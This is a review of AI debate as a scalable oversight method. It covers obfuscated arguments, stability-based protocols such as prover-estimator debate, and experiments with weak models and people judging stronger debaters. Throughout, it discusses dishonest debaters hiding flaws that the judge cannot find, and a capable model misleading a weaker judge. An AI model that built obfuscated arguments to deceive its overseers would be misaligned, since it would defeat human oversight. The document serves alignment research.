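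When a capable opponent finds no flaw in an argument, a judge can reasonably trust the argument more, but how much more depends on how easy a flaw would be to find. If a judge starts out 50% confident that the argument is sound, and the opponent would find an existing flaw 90% of the time, its failure to find one raises the judge's confidence to 91%. If the opponent would find one only 2% of the time, confidence rises to just 50.5%.

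The honest debater therefore needs to convince the judge that a flaw in its argument would be easy to find. In the discussion of Brown-Cohen and Irving's post, Barnes described this as the difference between the two sides of the factoring example. The debaters understand the mathematics behind the primality test well enough to tell quickly whether a step in its proof is right, but they have no similar understanding of where the factors lie. She hopes a protocol could detect this difference and accept long, fragile arguments that the debaters understand.

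*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* considers a way to test the opponent's claims about the factors of RSA-2048. The honest debater multiplies two primes it has chosen and asks a fresh copy of its opponent whether the product has factors in certain intervals. If the copy confidently gives wrong answers, the judge learns that its similar claims about RSA-2048 are worthless. But a commenter pointed out that the copy could say it doesn't know. The test also doesn't work for some other kinds of problem, because nobody can efficiently produce realistic examples with known solutions.

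### Sturdy and fragile arguments

True answers might usually have arguments that still hold despite a few errors. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) compares two arguments that rest on a majority of published papers. Suppose a debater claims that 66 of 99 papers are correct and support its conclusion. If fewer than half of the 99 actually do, at least 17 of those 66 claims must be false. Each random check then has about a 26% chance of finding a false claim, and five checks have more than a 75% chance of finding at least one.

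If the debater claims only 50 supporting papers, one false claim is enough to overturn the majority. Checking one of the 50 at random finds the false claim 2% of the time, and the opponent has to check all 50 to be sure. The two arguments have the same form and use the same number of papers, but a judge can efficiently check only the first.

The difference grows when each claim rests on another argument of the same kind. Li and colleagues prove that the number of checks needed to find a flawed claim grows at least in proportion to ρᵈ, where d is the number of levels and ρ measures how easily errors in the subclaims overturn the main claim. ρ is about 4 for the two-thirds majority and 50 for the bare majority. With three levels, the minimum number of checks is therefore about 4³ = 64 for the two-thirds majority and 50³ = 125,000 for the bare majority, apart from a constant factor. This limit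 applies to any protocol that learns about human judgment only by asking for verdicts on individual claims. To do better, a protocol would have to use further structure in those judgments.

Li and colleagues argue that people should be suspicious of arguments that rely on fuzzy human judgment at every step and fail if one judgment is wrong. That suspicion is reasonable for a claim about the research literature but less helpful for mathematical proofs, which need every step to be right. Barnes thinks it is easy to find things a model knows that have no short, sturdy argument, although she allows that they may be rare. Brown-Cohen and Irving leave open whether most questions have sturdy arguments in practice.

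### Whether stronger models could find the flaws

Language models are now much better at checking arguments than they were in 2020, so they might find flaws that human debaters missed. The evidence from 2026 is mixed. *FaithSieve* (Wang, Wu et al., 2026) gave GPT-5.4 proofs for 350 Olympiad problems and asked it to identify the first wrong step or say that the proof was correct. Its answer was exactly right in 72.3% of cases, and in 81.4% when a system broke the proofs into smaller steps and checked some of them with Lean, a language in which a computer can verify proofs. In *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026), a few models checked logic proofs with high overall accuracy, but every model did worse on the incorrect proofs.

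Models have more trouble with long records of work. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested whether six models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, could find the first mistake in records of AI agents doing software engineering and computer-use tasks. The highest accuracy was 26.8% on software engineering and 32.3% on computer use, and accuracy fell as the records got longer. The models were better at telling whether the agent had failed at all, much as a debater might know that a conclusion is wrong without knowing why. A much smaller model that the researchers trained for this task located mistakes more accurately than any of the six, so part of the difficulty may be a lack of training.

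In all of these tests, however, the correct labels came from people or programs that had already located the error, whereas obfuscated arguments are harder because nobody has located the flaw. Better models may also write better obfuscated arguments, and they won't factor RSA-2048 unless someone discovers a much faster method. A reply in the discussion of *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* suggests giving the opponent more computing time and seeing whether the verdict changes. This could work when more effort gradually improves the answer, but a search for a factor reveals almost nothing until it succeeds.

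As of October 2026, there appears to be no published test of whether current models can win debates with obfuscated arguments, meaning arguments whose flaw neither side can find. Irving wrote in 2025 that experiments since the original work had been too underpowered to detect the problem. Elasky and colleagues say that a safety case based on debate would need an assumption about obfuscated arguments, and that they did not test the full case.

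Guan and Hou (2026) came closest to testing this in *When Debate Fails*, where they trained two copies of a small model, Llama-3.2-1B, in a protocol designed to prevent obfuscation. The training did not produce truthful debates. However, the debates were about reading comprehension questions, which Guan and Hou assumed anyone with basic reading skills could easily answer. The result shows that the protocol was hard to train with a very small model, but it remains unclear how larger models would handle an argument whose flaw neither could find.

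## Protocols with proofs against hidden flaws

A debate protocol can stop obfuscated arguments from winning in two ways. It can accept only arguments in which the opponent can check every step, or it can let the opponent win without finding the flaw. Researchers have proved that each approach works under certain assumptions. Each also reduces completeness, because an honest debater may know that a claim is true without having an argument of the required kind.

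### Writing out the whole argument

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, take the first approach. One of their examples is a language model that drafts contracts. A misplaced comma can cost a company millions, so every passage matters, but developers can't pay lawyers to read a whole contract for each training example. In the simplest protocol, a person reads only a small part:

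1. Alice writes out her whole argument in steps that a person could judge.
2. Bob points to one step that he says is wrong.
3. The judge checks that step alone. Alice wins if it is right, and Bob wins if it is wrong.

Suppose the argument has T steps. If Alice's answer is right, she can make every step right, and Bob has nothing to attack. If her answer is wrong, at least one step must be wrong, and Bob can find it by doing each step himself and comparing the results. The honest debater's work therefore grows with T log T, which is only slightly more than solving the problem takes, and the number of human judgements doesn't grow with T. A dishonest debater with far more computing power gains nothing, because it still can't make a wrong step right.

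In this protocol, a correct claim can't get lost in a long transcript, because the judge never reads the whole transcript. Bob has to point the judge to one step, and the judge decides the debate on that step alone.

The proof assumes that both debaters can predict how a person would judge any step, so Bob can always find the error. Alice can't claim in a single step that a huge range of numbers contains no factor of RSA-2048, because nobody can judge that directly. She would have to write out a division for every number in the range, which no computer could finish.

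The drawback is that Alice must write the complete argument. A programmer, for example, would have to document how and why every piece of the code works, in enough detail to answer any plausible objection in advance. Such arguments can be very long. According to *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, justifying a rule of thumb that a model learned in training might take as many steps as there are items in the training data. With recursive debate, Alice would not have to write all this out, but she could use subclaims that neither side can judge.

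### When people disagree about a step

Human judges don't always agree, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues extend the protocol to uncertain judgements. In their example, Alice follows a plan for combining studies on whether caffeine helps college students learn, and leaves out one study because of a methodological flaw. She must state the probability, say 75%, that a person would agree the study is clearly flawed. If Bob challenges her, human raters judge whether it is clearly flawed, and Alice wins if the share who say yes is close enough to 75%.

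Small errors in such estimates can add up. If Alice shifts 1,000 estimates by a tenth of a percentage point each, Bob may be unable to prove any one of them wrong, yet the shifts together could reverse the conclusion. The theorem therefore requires that if no judgement's probability changes by more than some amount, the probability of the plan's final answer changes by at most K times that amount.

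The number of human ratings grows with K². For a plan with T steps, K can be as large as roughly T, and the protocol saves effort only if K is well below the square root of T. Even when K is 1 and the number of ratings doesn't grow with T, a challenge takes about 20 million ratings with the constants in the paper.

### Betting against the opponent's probabilities

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* takes the second approach. It keeps recursion but no longer requires the opponent to find the flaw. Alice, the prover, splits her claim into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, estimates the probability that each one is true. If Alice thinks one of his probabilities is wrong, she has to say which one and whether it is too high or too low.

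The debate works as follows:

1. Alice says whether the main claim is true or false, and Bob gives a probability that it is true. The closer Bob's probability is to her answer, the better her chance of a small starting reward.
2. Alice says whether Bob's latest probability is too high, too low or about right. She then splits the claim into q subclaims.
3. Bob gives a probability for every possible combination of true and false subclaims. These imply a new probability for the claim that Alice has just split.
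4. If the new probability differs from the old one in the direction Alice named, she gains points in proportion to the difference. If it differs in the other direction, she loses points.
5. Alice chooses one subclaim, and the debaters repeat steps 2 to 4 with it.
6. After d levels of splitting, a person judges the last claim. Alice gains or loses points according to how far Bob's probability was from the verdict and whether she named the right direction.

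Bob loses whatever Alice gains. A copy of Alice that has not seen the debate supplies the evidence for the last check, so Alice can't adapt that evidence to the branch she has chosen.

The paper illustrates this with a code review like the one described earlier. A reviewer who can't point to a bug can still tell where bugs are likely and ask for tests. Alice needs enough tests that together they make it likely the code works, even if Bob doubts each one. If the code fails in a way neither can find, Bob can give low probabilities to Alice's claims, and she can't reliably tell which of his doubts are unreasonable.

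### An argument with one flaw that nobody can find

Suppose Alice defends a false claim with ten subclaims, all of which must be true for the claim to hold. Exactly one is false, and neither debater has any idea which. Bob gives the main claim a probability of 0%. He then says that exactly one subclaim is false and that each is equally likely to be the false one. Each subclaim is therefore 90% likely to be true, but there is no chance that all ten are. This matches the 0% Bob gave the main claim, so Alice can't catch him in an inconsistency.

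She now chooses a subclaim. Nine times out of ten it is true, and Bob's estimate was too low by only 0.1. One time in ten it is false, and his estimate was too high by 0.9. If she says "too low" and a person checks the subclaim, her average gain is

0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0

If the debate goes one level deeper, Alice splits the chosen subclaim into ten parts and again hides any flaw in one of them. Each part now has a 1% chance of being false, so Bob says 99%. His error is usually just 0.01, and Alice's average gain is still zero:

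0.99 × 0.01 − 0.01 × 0.99 = 0

Under the older recursive rules, Bob would have had to guess the false subclaim twice in a row, so he would have won only 1% of the time. Here he only has to give probabilities that Alice can't beat, much as a bookmaker can set odds without knowing which horse will win. If Alice knew which subclaims were true, she could choose one of them, say Bob's probability was "too low", and gain every time. Bob's probabilities therefore have to reflect whatever Alice knows, but he doesn't need to know more than she does.

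### Stability

Bob could use the same trick against a true claim. Suppose all ten subclaims are true and Alice knows it. If Bob says that exactly one is false, without saying which, he is completely wrong about the main claim but off by only 0.1 on each subclaim. Alice will gain only a little from his error. The protocol therefore needs arguments in which a large error about the main claim implies a large error about at least one subclaim.

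Stability measures this. Let z be the list of true answers to the q subclaims, and let M be the rule that turns these answers into a verdict on the claim. Now replace z with a random list z′ in which each answer has a probability of at most ε of being wrong. The errors may be linked in any way, as they are when exactly one answer is wrong. The split is ρ-stable if, for every ε and every such z′,

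P[M(z′) ≠ M(z)] ≤ ρε

A lower ρ means a sturdier argument. In the paper's example, the question is whether most studies find that a drug works, and two-thirds of them do. To overturn the majority, errors must affect one-sixth of all studies, or a quarter of the favourable ones. If the errors fall on a random quarter of the favourable studies, each of these has a 1/4 chance of being wrong, and the verdict is certain to be wrong. The verdict's probability of error is four times that of each favourable study, so ρ is 4. It stays at about 4 whether there are 100 studies or 10,000.

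A claim that requires all q of its subclaims to be true is much more fragile. If exactly one answer, chosen at random, is wrong, each answer has a 1/q chance of being wrong, but the verdict is always wrong, so ρ is at least q. ρ can't be higher than q, because the chance that any of the q answers is wrong is at most q times ε.

When all the true subclaims matter equally, ρ is their number divided by the number of errors needed to overturn the claim:

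| What the claim requires | True subclaims | Errors needed to overturn it | ρ |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of 10 subclaims | 10 | 1 | 10 |
| A majority of 99 subclaims | 66 | 17 | 3.9 |
| A majority of 99 subclaims | 99 | 50 | 2.0 |
| At least one of 10 subclaims | 10 | 10 | 1 |

An earlier version of the paper defined stability incorrectly, which made its main theorem wrong. That definition limited changes in conditional probabilities (the probability of one subclaim given the answers to others). The July 2026 version instead limits changes in each subclaim's overall probability, as in the definition above. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and fixed the error and are now co-authors.

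The two measures can differ widely, as in the ten-subclaim example. When Bob says that exactly one subclaim is false, the overall probability of each falls from 100% to 90%, but the probability that the tenth is true given that the first nine are true falls from 100% to 0%. Alice can bet on only one subclaim at a time, so the overall probabilities determine what she can win.

### What the theorems guarantee

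The completeness theorem covers questions for which Alice can answer every subclaim correctly and has a ρ-stable way of splitting each claim. If each of these conditions fails for at most a share γ of questions, then on at least 1 − 2γ of all questions an honest Alice can expect a payoff of at least

1/ρ^(d+1)

This holds no matter how Bob plays or how much computing power he has. If Bob is wrong about a claim by some amount, stability means he must either contradict himself or be wrong about some subclaim by at least that amount divided by ρ. His error can therefore shrink by up to a factor of ρ at each level, but the protocol multiplies the points at stake by ρ at each level, so Alice's gain when she finally catches him outweighs everything she lost earlier.

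The soundness theorem covers every strategy that Alice might use, including unstable and obfuscated arguments. For each one, there is a strategy for Bob that limits her average payoff to

(share of questions she answers correctly)/ρ^(d+1) + η

where η is a margin of error that can be made smaller by giving Bob more computing power. With ρ = 4 and d = 3, an Alice who is always right can expect at least 1/256, or 0.0039. An Alice who is right 70% of the time gets at most 0.0027 + η. To tell them apart, η must be below about 0.0012.

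Soundness doesn't require stability. The protocol may reject a true answer if the only arguments for it are unstable, but Alice still can't gain by giving a false answer.

Bob's strategy takes a number of steps proportional to

q × 2^(3q) × n × d²/η²

where n is the length of the question, and each step may include a query to Alice's own strategy. Halving η therefore makes Bob's work four times as large. The number of subclaims matters even more, since q × 2^(3q) is 128 for two subclaims, about 164,000 for five and 10.7 billion for ten. The cost grows exponentially because Bob has to consider every combination of true and false answers, and ten subclaims have 1,024 combinations.

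This is a serious limitation for the drug example, whose stability comes from having many studies. With 99 studies as subclaims, 2^(3q) has 90 digits. The theorem treats q as a small constant, so a large body of evidence would have to be split into smaller groups over several levels, and each extra level divides the guaranteed payoff by ρ again.

The proof also shows only that a good strategy for Bob exists. The procedure in the proof starts with uniform probabilities and adjusts them whenever Alice could tell them from the truth. After a limited number of adjustments, Alice has no advantage left. Nobody can run this procedure in practice, because each adjustment requires the true answers, so developers would have to hope that training finds probabilities that are about as good.

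### What happens to long proofs

A mathematical proof usually needs every step to be right, so splitting it into q parts gives ρ = q. Suppose a developer sets ρ to 4, but Alice defends a true claim with ten subclaims, each of which rests on ten more. An honest Bob would lose 1/4³, or about 0.016 points. If he instead says at each level that there is a single flaw somewhere, each of his estimates for the final parts is off by only 0.01, so he loses only 0.01 points and does better by doubting the true claim than by accepting it.

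Setting ρ to 10 removes this incentive but lowers the guaranteed payoff to 1/1,000. Smaller splits don't help either. A proof with 1,024 steps can be halved ten times, and each split has a stability of 2, but the guaranteed payoff is 1/2¹¹, or 1/2,048. Training would need roughly as many debates as the proof has steps before it showed a useful difference between honest and dishonest answers.

The protocol is efficient only when ρ is much smaller than q. The paper suggests requiring Lean proofs for mathematical subclaims and debating only claims that rest on uncertain evidence. This wouldn't cover a long chain of informal reasoning in which every step matters.

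An honest debater may also be able to restructure its argument, because Alice needs only one stable way to split a claim, even if most ways are unstable. If she has several independent arguments for the claim and any one of them would be enough, splitting the claim into those arguments has a stability of 1. Each argument may still be fragile at the next level down.

### Letting the opponent pick at random

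Li and colleagues also designed a protocol that doesn't use probabilities from Bob. Alice splits her claim into subclaims and states whether each is true. If ρ is above an agreed limit, Bob can show this, and Alice loses immediately. Otherwise, Bob picks a subclaim at random, with more important subclaims more likely to be picked. The debate continues with that subclaim until a person judges the last one.

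Bob works out these chances by giving each subclaim a weight. Any set of errors that could overturn the claim must have a total weight of at least 1, and Bob makes the sum of all weights as small as possible. Suppose a finding holds if the dataset is genuine and at least two of three statistical tests are right, and Alice says all four subclaims are true. An error about the dataset alone would overturn the finding, so that subclaim gets a weight of 1. If the dataset is genuine, it takes errors about two tests to overturn the finding, so each test gets 1/2. The weights add up to 2.5, which equals ρ.

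| Subclaim | Weight | Chance that Bob picks it |
|---|---|---|
| The dataset is genuine | 1 | 40% |
| Each of the three tests is right | 0.5 | 20% |

If the finding is false, either the dataset claim is false or at least two of the tests are wrong. Either way, Bob has at least a 40% (1/ρ) chance of picking a false subclaim. He needs to understand how the argument fits together, but not whether any of the four subclaims is true. Alice therefore no longer benefits from a flaw that neither debater can find.

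If Alice's answer is false, Bob catches her with probability at least 1/ρᵈ in each run. With ρ = 4 and d = 3 levels, this is 1/64, so 191 runs, each needing one human judgement, are enough to catch her at least 95% of the time. If every claim had 99 subclaims, the full tree would have about 970,000 claims at the bottom. Under Li and colleagues' lower bound, any checker that is right at least 95% of the time needs at least 58 judgements on an argument like this, as long as the questions at the bottom are all different.

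This protocol handles the same class of stable problems as prover-estimator debate but has stronger guarantees:

| | Prover-estimator debate | Li and colleagues' protocol |
|---|---|---|
| What Bob provides | Probabilities for combinations of subclaims | A weighted random choice |
| Soundness | On average over many questions | On every question |
| Bob's best strategy | Depends on Alice's strategy | The same whatever Alice does |
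| Arguments with ρ above the limit | Honest Alice loses her guarantee | Alice loses at once |

It still requires Alice to answer every subclaim correctly, and both sides must agree in advance on how subclaims combine. It also doesn't help with long proofs. A 1,024-step proof passes the sensitivity test if Alice repeatedly splits it in half, but Bob would catch a single error in only one run out of 1,024.

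### Doing without an opponent

Debate may be unnecessary when an argument is robust enough to verify with random checks. In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) object that debate assumes two equally capable models, one of which is truthful. They design protocols with a single prover for computations that rely on many human judgements and whose results would stay the same if a small share of those judgements changed. If changing the result takes errors in more than 1% of the judgements, 300 random checks will find an error in a changed result about 95% of the time.

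The prover could change its other answers after learning which ones the judge will check. Chen and colleagues prevent this in one protocol by making the prover first send checksums, short codes that depend on all its answers. They also cite a proof that no single-prover protocol can work efficiently for every computation. If the result depends on every judgement being right, the judge has to check them all.

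These protocols need an exact description of the whole computation at the start, whereas debaters can decide how to split a claim as they go. An opposing model therefore remains useful when nobody can write that description in advance, but a developer who has the description could do without the opposing model.

### How much the judge has to read

*Debate is efficient with your time* considers only the judge's workload. It defines debate query complexity as the smallest number of bits a judge can read, from the question and the transcript together, and still reach the right answer whatever the dishonest debater does.

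The main construction treats the problem as a circuit of s simple logic gates. Alice writes down the output of every gate. Bob either accepts her result or points to a gate whose output doesn't follow from its two inputs. The judge reads Bob's pointer, which takes log₂ s bits, and then three more bits for the gate's output and its inputs. The total is

log₂ s + 3

For a circuit with a million gates, the judge reads about 23 bits out of more than a million. The judge can't do much better, because any question whose answer depends on all n bits of its input requires reading at least log₂ n bits. Letting the judge choose bits at random lowers this minimum by no more than three bits.

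The paper also gives a figure of around 20 queries for an input of a million bits, regardless of how complex the problem is. That is optimistic as a general figure, because the number of bits the judge reads grows with the size of the circuit, from about 23 for a million gates to about 43 for a trillion. Even 43 bits is very little to read, so a long transcript need not overload the judge if the debaters can direct attention to the right place.

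Finding the wrong gate is the hard part, but the theorem assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, so Bob can always find it and obfuscated arguments never arise. The paper leaves open whether the judge can still read so little when the debaters have limited computing power. The theorem also counts how many bits the judge reads, not how hard they are to judge, and comparing one gate with its inputs is far easier than deciding whether a study has a serious flaw.

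### From the theorems to language models

Training might not reach the Stackelberg equilibrium that the prover-estimator theorems describe, in which Alice chooses her strategy first, knowing that Bob will respond as well as he can. If both debaters are close enough to this equilibrium, Alice is right on a fraction of more than 1 − 5ε of questions. Reaching 95% accuracy with ρ = 4 and d = 3 requires that neither debater could raise its average payoff by more than about 0.00004 points, although the last round alone can be worth up to 1 point. Alice must also know the answers and have stable arguments on all but about 4 in 100,000 questions.

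A developer could in principle use Alice's average payoff to tell whether training has worked, because the most she can earn is lower when her answers are wrong. But this limit applies only when Bob responds well. If training leaves Bob with poor probabilities, Alice can earn a high payoff with wrong answers. The paper recommends updating Bob several times for every update to Alice, so that she faces an opponent adapted to her current strategy. Li and colleagues expect their protocol to be easier to train, because honest play is each debater's best choice whatever the other does.

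The theorems also assume that an honest Alice can keep splitting a claim into subclaims she can answer until she reaches one a person can judge, which may be impossible for answers reached by intuition. The rule for combining subclaims is easy to state when a claim depends on what a majority of studies found, but in a legal or historical argument, the debaters might disagree about how much each piece of evidence should count.

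The judge at the bottom of the tree must be accurate too. If a human judge wrongly rejects 1% of true claims, and Alice loses if she fails any of the 191 runs in the earlier example, she would lose 85% of the time when her answer is right. The judge could instead decide by how often Alice fails. An honest Alice would fail 1% of runs, while a dishonest one would fail at least 2.5% if the judge recognised every false claim. Telling these rates apart takes more runs, and the gap shrinks as the tree gets deeper.

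Repetition doesn't help if people consistently make the same mistake about a kind of claim. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether debate can work when human judgement is wrong on some set of questions, and the prover-estimator paper also lists systematic human error as a problem for future work.

None of the papers on these debate protocols tests them with language models. The prover-estimator paper recommends that such tests give the debaters different roles and ask for explicit probabilities. An experimenter could have both models read an argument step by step, then compare the probabilities they assign to each step being true. Guan and Hou's trial was unsuccessful, but it used a very small model, so it doesn't show whether the theorems' assumptions would hold for a more capable one.

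## When a debate helps a weaker judge

Even when a protocol narrows a dispute well, a judge has to decide what is left, and the judge usually knows less than the debaters. Anyone building a debate system therefore has to choose which judge to pair with which debaters. Researchers have mostly studied this by prompting existing models to argue, without training them to win debates, and measuring how often a person or a weaker model reaches the right verdict.

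### When the debaters can read something the judge can't

The earliest studies used hard questions about long stories. In 2022, Parrish and colleagues had people argue for competing answers in one or two turns, but this did not significantly improve the judges' accuracy. In 2023, Michael and colleagues hid the story from the judges. When skilled people argued, judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy, but debate didn't help when GPT-4 argued instead.

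*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* reported that debates between AI models clearly helped the judge. Two copies of GPT-4-Turbo read a science-fiction story and argued for opposite answers over three rounds. The judge saw only their arguments and the passages they quoted.

| What the judge had | AI judge | Human judges |
|---|---|---|
| Question and answers only | 48% | 60% |
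| Consultancy | 54% | 78% |
| Debate | 76% | 88% |

The study also made the debaters more persuasive by generating up to 16 versions of each argument and keeping the one that another model rated most likely to convince the judge. This raised the judge's accuracy in debates, because it helped the side with the right answer more than the side with the wrong one. It lowered accuracy in consultancies, where the wrong side benefited more because no opponent could quote the passage that contradicted its argument.

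An AI judge that could read the whole story was right 92.5% of the time, so debate recovered much of the accuracy a judge loses by not reading it. Debate may have helped more by finding evidence than by exposing bad reasoning. Irving raised this problem in Quanta Magazine when he asked, "What is the dimension along which the debaters know more?"

### When the judge can see everything

*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) tested debates with and without hidden text. It used 128 questions from each of nine datasets covering reading, mathematics, logic, science and images. Gemini 1.5 Pro debated, and the judges ranged from the much weaker Gemma 7B to Gemini 1.5 Pro itself.

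Debate beat consultancy on every set. When the judge couldn't see the source text, debate also beat letting the judge answer alone, although giving the judge the text worked better. When the judge had the same information as the debaters, debate had little or no advantage over the judge answering alone. Kenton and colleagues suspect this is partly because developers tune models to answer questions directly, which leaves the models unfamiliar with judging debates, but did not test this.

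They also regard consultancy with an assigned answer as a weak baseline. When they let the consultant choose its answer, the judge was equally convinced whether the choice was right or wrong. When they added an opponent who had to argue against the chosen answer, the judge did slightly worse than with the consultant alone if the choice was right, and much better if it was wrong.

### A critic that is free to agree

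Elasky and colleagues let the critic agree with the proposer instead of requiring it to oppose. The proposer and critic are copies of the same strong model. They write two rounds of speeches, and a weaker model then judges whether the proposer's solution is correct.

The first version of the study, from May 2026, covered 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles from ARC-AGI-2. In June, *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal) added more than 700 competition mathematics problems. The table gives the change in accuracy from consultancy to debate, in percentage points, and an asterisk marks changes that chance could explain. The other columns give macro-F1, a score from 0 to 1 that gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong solutions. The reliability of that score is disputed, but the accuracy figures point in the same direction.

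| Task | Debaters and judge | Accuracy gain | Solution only | Consultancy | Solution and one critique | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | 10.8 | 0.719 | 0.766 | 0.896 | 0.906 |
| Logic | Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | 10.9 | 0.621 | 0.615 | 0.761 | 0.773 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 7.6 | 0.661 | 0.692 | 0.846 | 0.833 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 1.3* | 0.789 | 0.777 | 0.773 | 0.791 |
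| Code | Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 0.6* | 0.729 | 0.741 | 0.752 | 0.739 |
| Maths | gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 5.0 | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.727 | 0.746 |
| Maths | Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 2.5 | 0.641 | 0.535 | 0.709 | 0.690 |
| Maths | Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 1.5* | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.625 | 0.575 |

Debate was significantly more accurate than consultancy in five of the eight pairings. It clearly beat showing the judge only the solution in four pairings, which involved the Gemini, Opus and larger Qwen models. In mathematics, the gpt-oss judge scored 0.746 after a debate and 0.750 when it saw only the solution, so its 5.0-point gain over consultancy came from avoiding the harm done by a one-sided defence. The weakest judge, Qwen3-4B, did worse on mathematics after a full debate than with no speeches.

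Where debate helped in the May experiments, it mainly stopped judges from accepting wrong solutions. The false positive rate fell by 7.3 to 10.0 points, and the judges rejected about as many right solutions as before. In earlier experiments by the same researchers, both debaters could propose solutions, and debate made judges far more credulous. The researchers abandoned that format because debaters judged only on their own answers have no reason to engage with each other.

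The size of the gain depends on the judge's prompt. For the larger Qwen models on code, a simpler prompt cut debate's advantage over consultancy from 14.0 to 7.3 points of macro-F1 by raising the judge's score after consultancy. The gain doesn't seem to come from extra computation, since adding a second independent consultant did not significantly improve the same judge's score.

### What the critic has to add

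Elasky and colleagues explain why debate helps some pairings of critic and judge but not others with two conditions. The critic must be better at telling right solutions from wrong ones than the judge is when the judge sees only the solution. The judge must also check the criticism instead of summarising it.

On code, debate did not help in two pairings where the critic had little or no advantage over its judge in classifying solutions. The gpt-oss critic was slightly worse than its judge, and the smaller Qwen critic was only 0.7 points better. So it isn't enough for the debaters to be stronger at solving problems, or for a model to be better at checking solutions than at producing them, which was true in every pairing.

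The researchers reviewed a sample of verdicts to see how often the judge had worked through the problem itself. In the pairings where debate helped, judges did so in at least 91% of their correct verdicts after a full debate. The gpt-oss judge did so in 82% of its correct verdicts after consultancy but only 31% after debate. For Qwen3-4B, the figure fell from 67% to 53%. After a critic had spoken, these two judges tended to report what each side had claimed.

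In the May study, both conditions held in three pairings and both failed in the other two, so we can't tell from the data whether one matters without the other. The June results also cast doubt on how much even the better judges check. The table shows the judge's recall (the share of solutions of a given kind that it labels correctly) when the critic was right and when it was wrong.

| Debaters and judge | Critic right | Critic wrong |
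|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 0.903 | 0.564 |
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 0.875 | 0.466 |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 0.775 | 0.522 |

The critic errs on harder problems, which explains some of this drop. The judge and critic also came from the same or closely related model families, so they may share blind spots. Even so, Elasky and colleagues think their judges were probably "just rubber stamping" the critic, although the prompt told the judges to verify the solution themselves. The earlier review doesn't rule this out, because it gave checking rates only for correct verdicts. In the pairings where debate helped, the judge's final score was also within 3 points of the critic's.

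A judge who mostly follows the critic can only be as good as the critic allows. Treat the recall figures for the larger Qwen models as accuracies, and let *k* be the share of solutions that the critic classifies correctly. The judge's accuracy is then

0.875k + 0.466(1 − k)

The judge is right 83% of the time with k = 0.9 and 75% of the time with k = 0.7. If the judge would be right 80% of the time alone, the first critic helps and the second hurts. A critic has to be right about 82% of the time to help this judge. Before adding a critic, a builder can use problems with known answers to measure how often the judge is right alone and how often the critic is right.

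### Whether the replies matter

In theory, replies protect a correct claim from false objections. Elasky and colleagues tested this by removing every speech after the critic's opening statement. In the pairings where debate helped, the judge gave the same verdict as it did after the full debate in 94–99% of cases, and its score did not change measurably. The opening critique alone therefore provided the whole benefit, with less computation.

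A builder who only needs a verdict can therefore omit the replies, which also leaves less text for a correct claim to get lost in. This result is probably specific to critics like these, which mostly erred by failing to notice that a solution was wrong. Replies can't fix that mistake, because the critic has raised no objection to answer. A critic that often attacked correct solutions would give the proposer more to answer. The experiment also did not test whether replies are useful for training.

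In the comments on the June post, a researcher who had worked on earlier debate experiments objected that this procedure wasn't adversarial debate. "It just sounds like a scaffolded grader," the researcher wrote, meaning a judge with some extra help. The authors agreed that their debate is collaborative. They chose the format because it allows a fair comparison with a consultant that also picks its own answer, and they plan to test both kinds of debate under training.

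The experiments show that an honest second opinion can help a weaker judge, but not that competition would force a dishonest model to provide one. Scalable oversight has to work even when a capable model might try to mislead the judge. If the critic is a copy of that model and is free to agree, it may endorse the error. The proposed reward scheme would penalise both debaters for agreeing on a wrong solution, but that requires a judge who can tell that the solution is wrong.

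### What people believe before the debate

Human judges bring their own beliefs to a debate. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* had 68 people judge claims about COVID-19, such as whether homemade cloth masks block fewer aerosols than surgical ones. Half held mainstream views on the pandemic and half were sceptics. GPT-4o argued both sides in 448 debates and one assigned side in 448 consultancies, and the judges could ask questions.

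Judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with debate and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% with consultancy. Most of the difference came from people with mainstream views, who ended 15.2 points higher with debate than with consultancy. Among sceptics, the advantage was 4.7 points, which could be due to chance.

Debate was especially good at keeping judges from abandoning right answers. Judges with mainstream views switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 8.6% of debates, compared with 22.9% of consultancies. When a judge of either kind started out right and the consultant argued for the wrong answer, the judge ended with the right answer only 49.3% of the time. In a debate, the other debater still argued for the judge's original answer.

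Confidence improved less than accuracy. The study measured confidence with the Brier score, the average squared gap between stated confidence and the actual outcome (lower is better). Judges scored 0.231 after debate and 0.335 after consultancy. Always saying 50% would score 0.25, so the judges' confidence carried little information even after debate.

AI judges did about as well as people. GPT-4o was right 69.8% of the time after debate, and 78.5% when it took on the human participants' backgrounds and beliefs and the debaters knew what these were. But GPT-4o was also the debater, so the judge was no weaker than the debaters. The experiments also covered claims about climate change, but only with AI judges.

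### Where people gained and models didn't

Carro and colleagues compared people and models more directly. They wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, about ten little-known developments in science and technology, such as mirror life and supersonic aviation. For each pair, one copy of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for the true statement and another for the false one, in three turns of up to 100 words each. The full study had 507 human participants in five conditions, and AI judges made more than 75,000 decisions.

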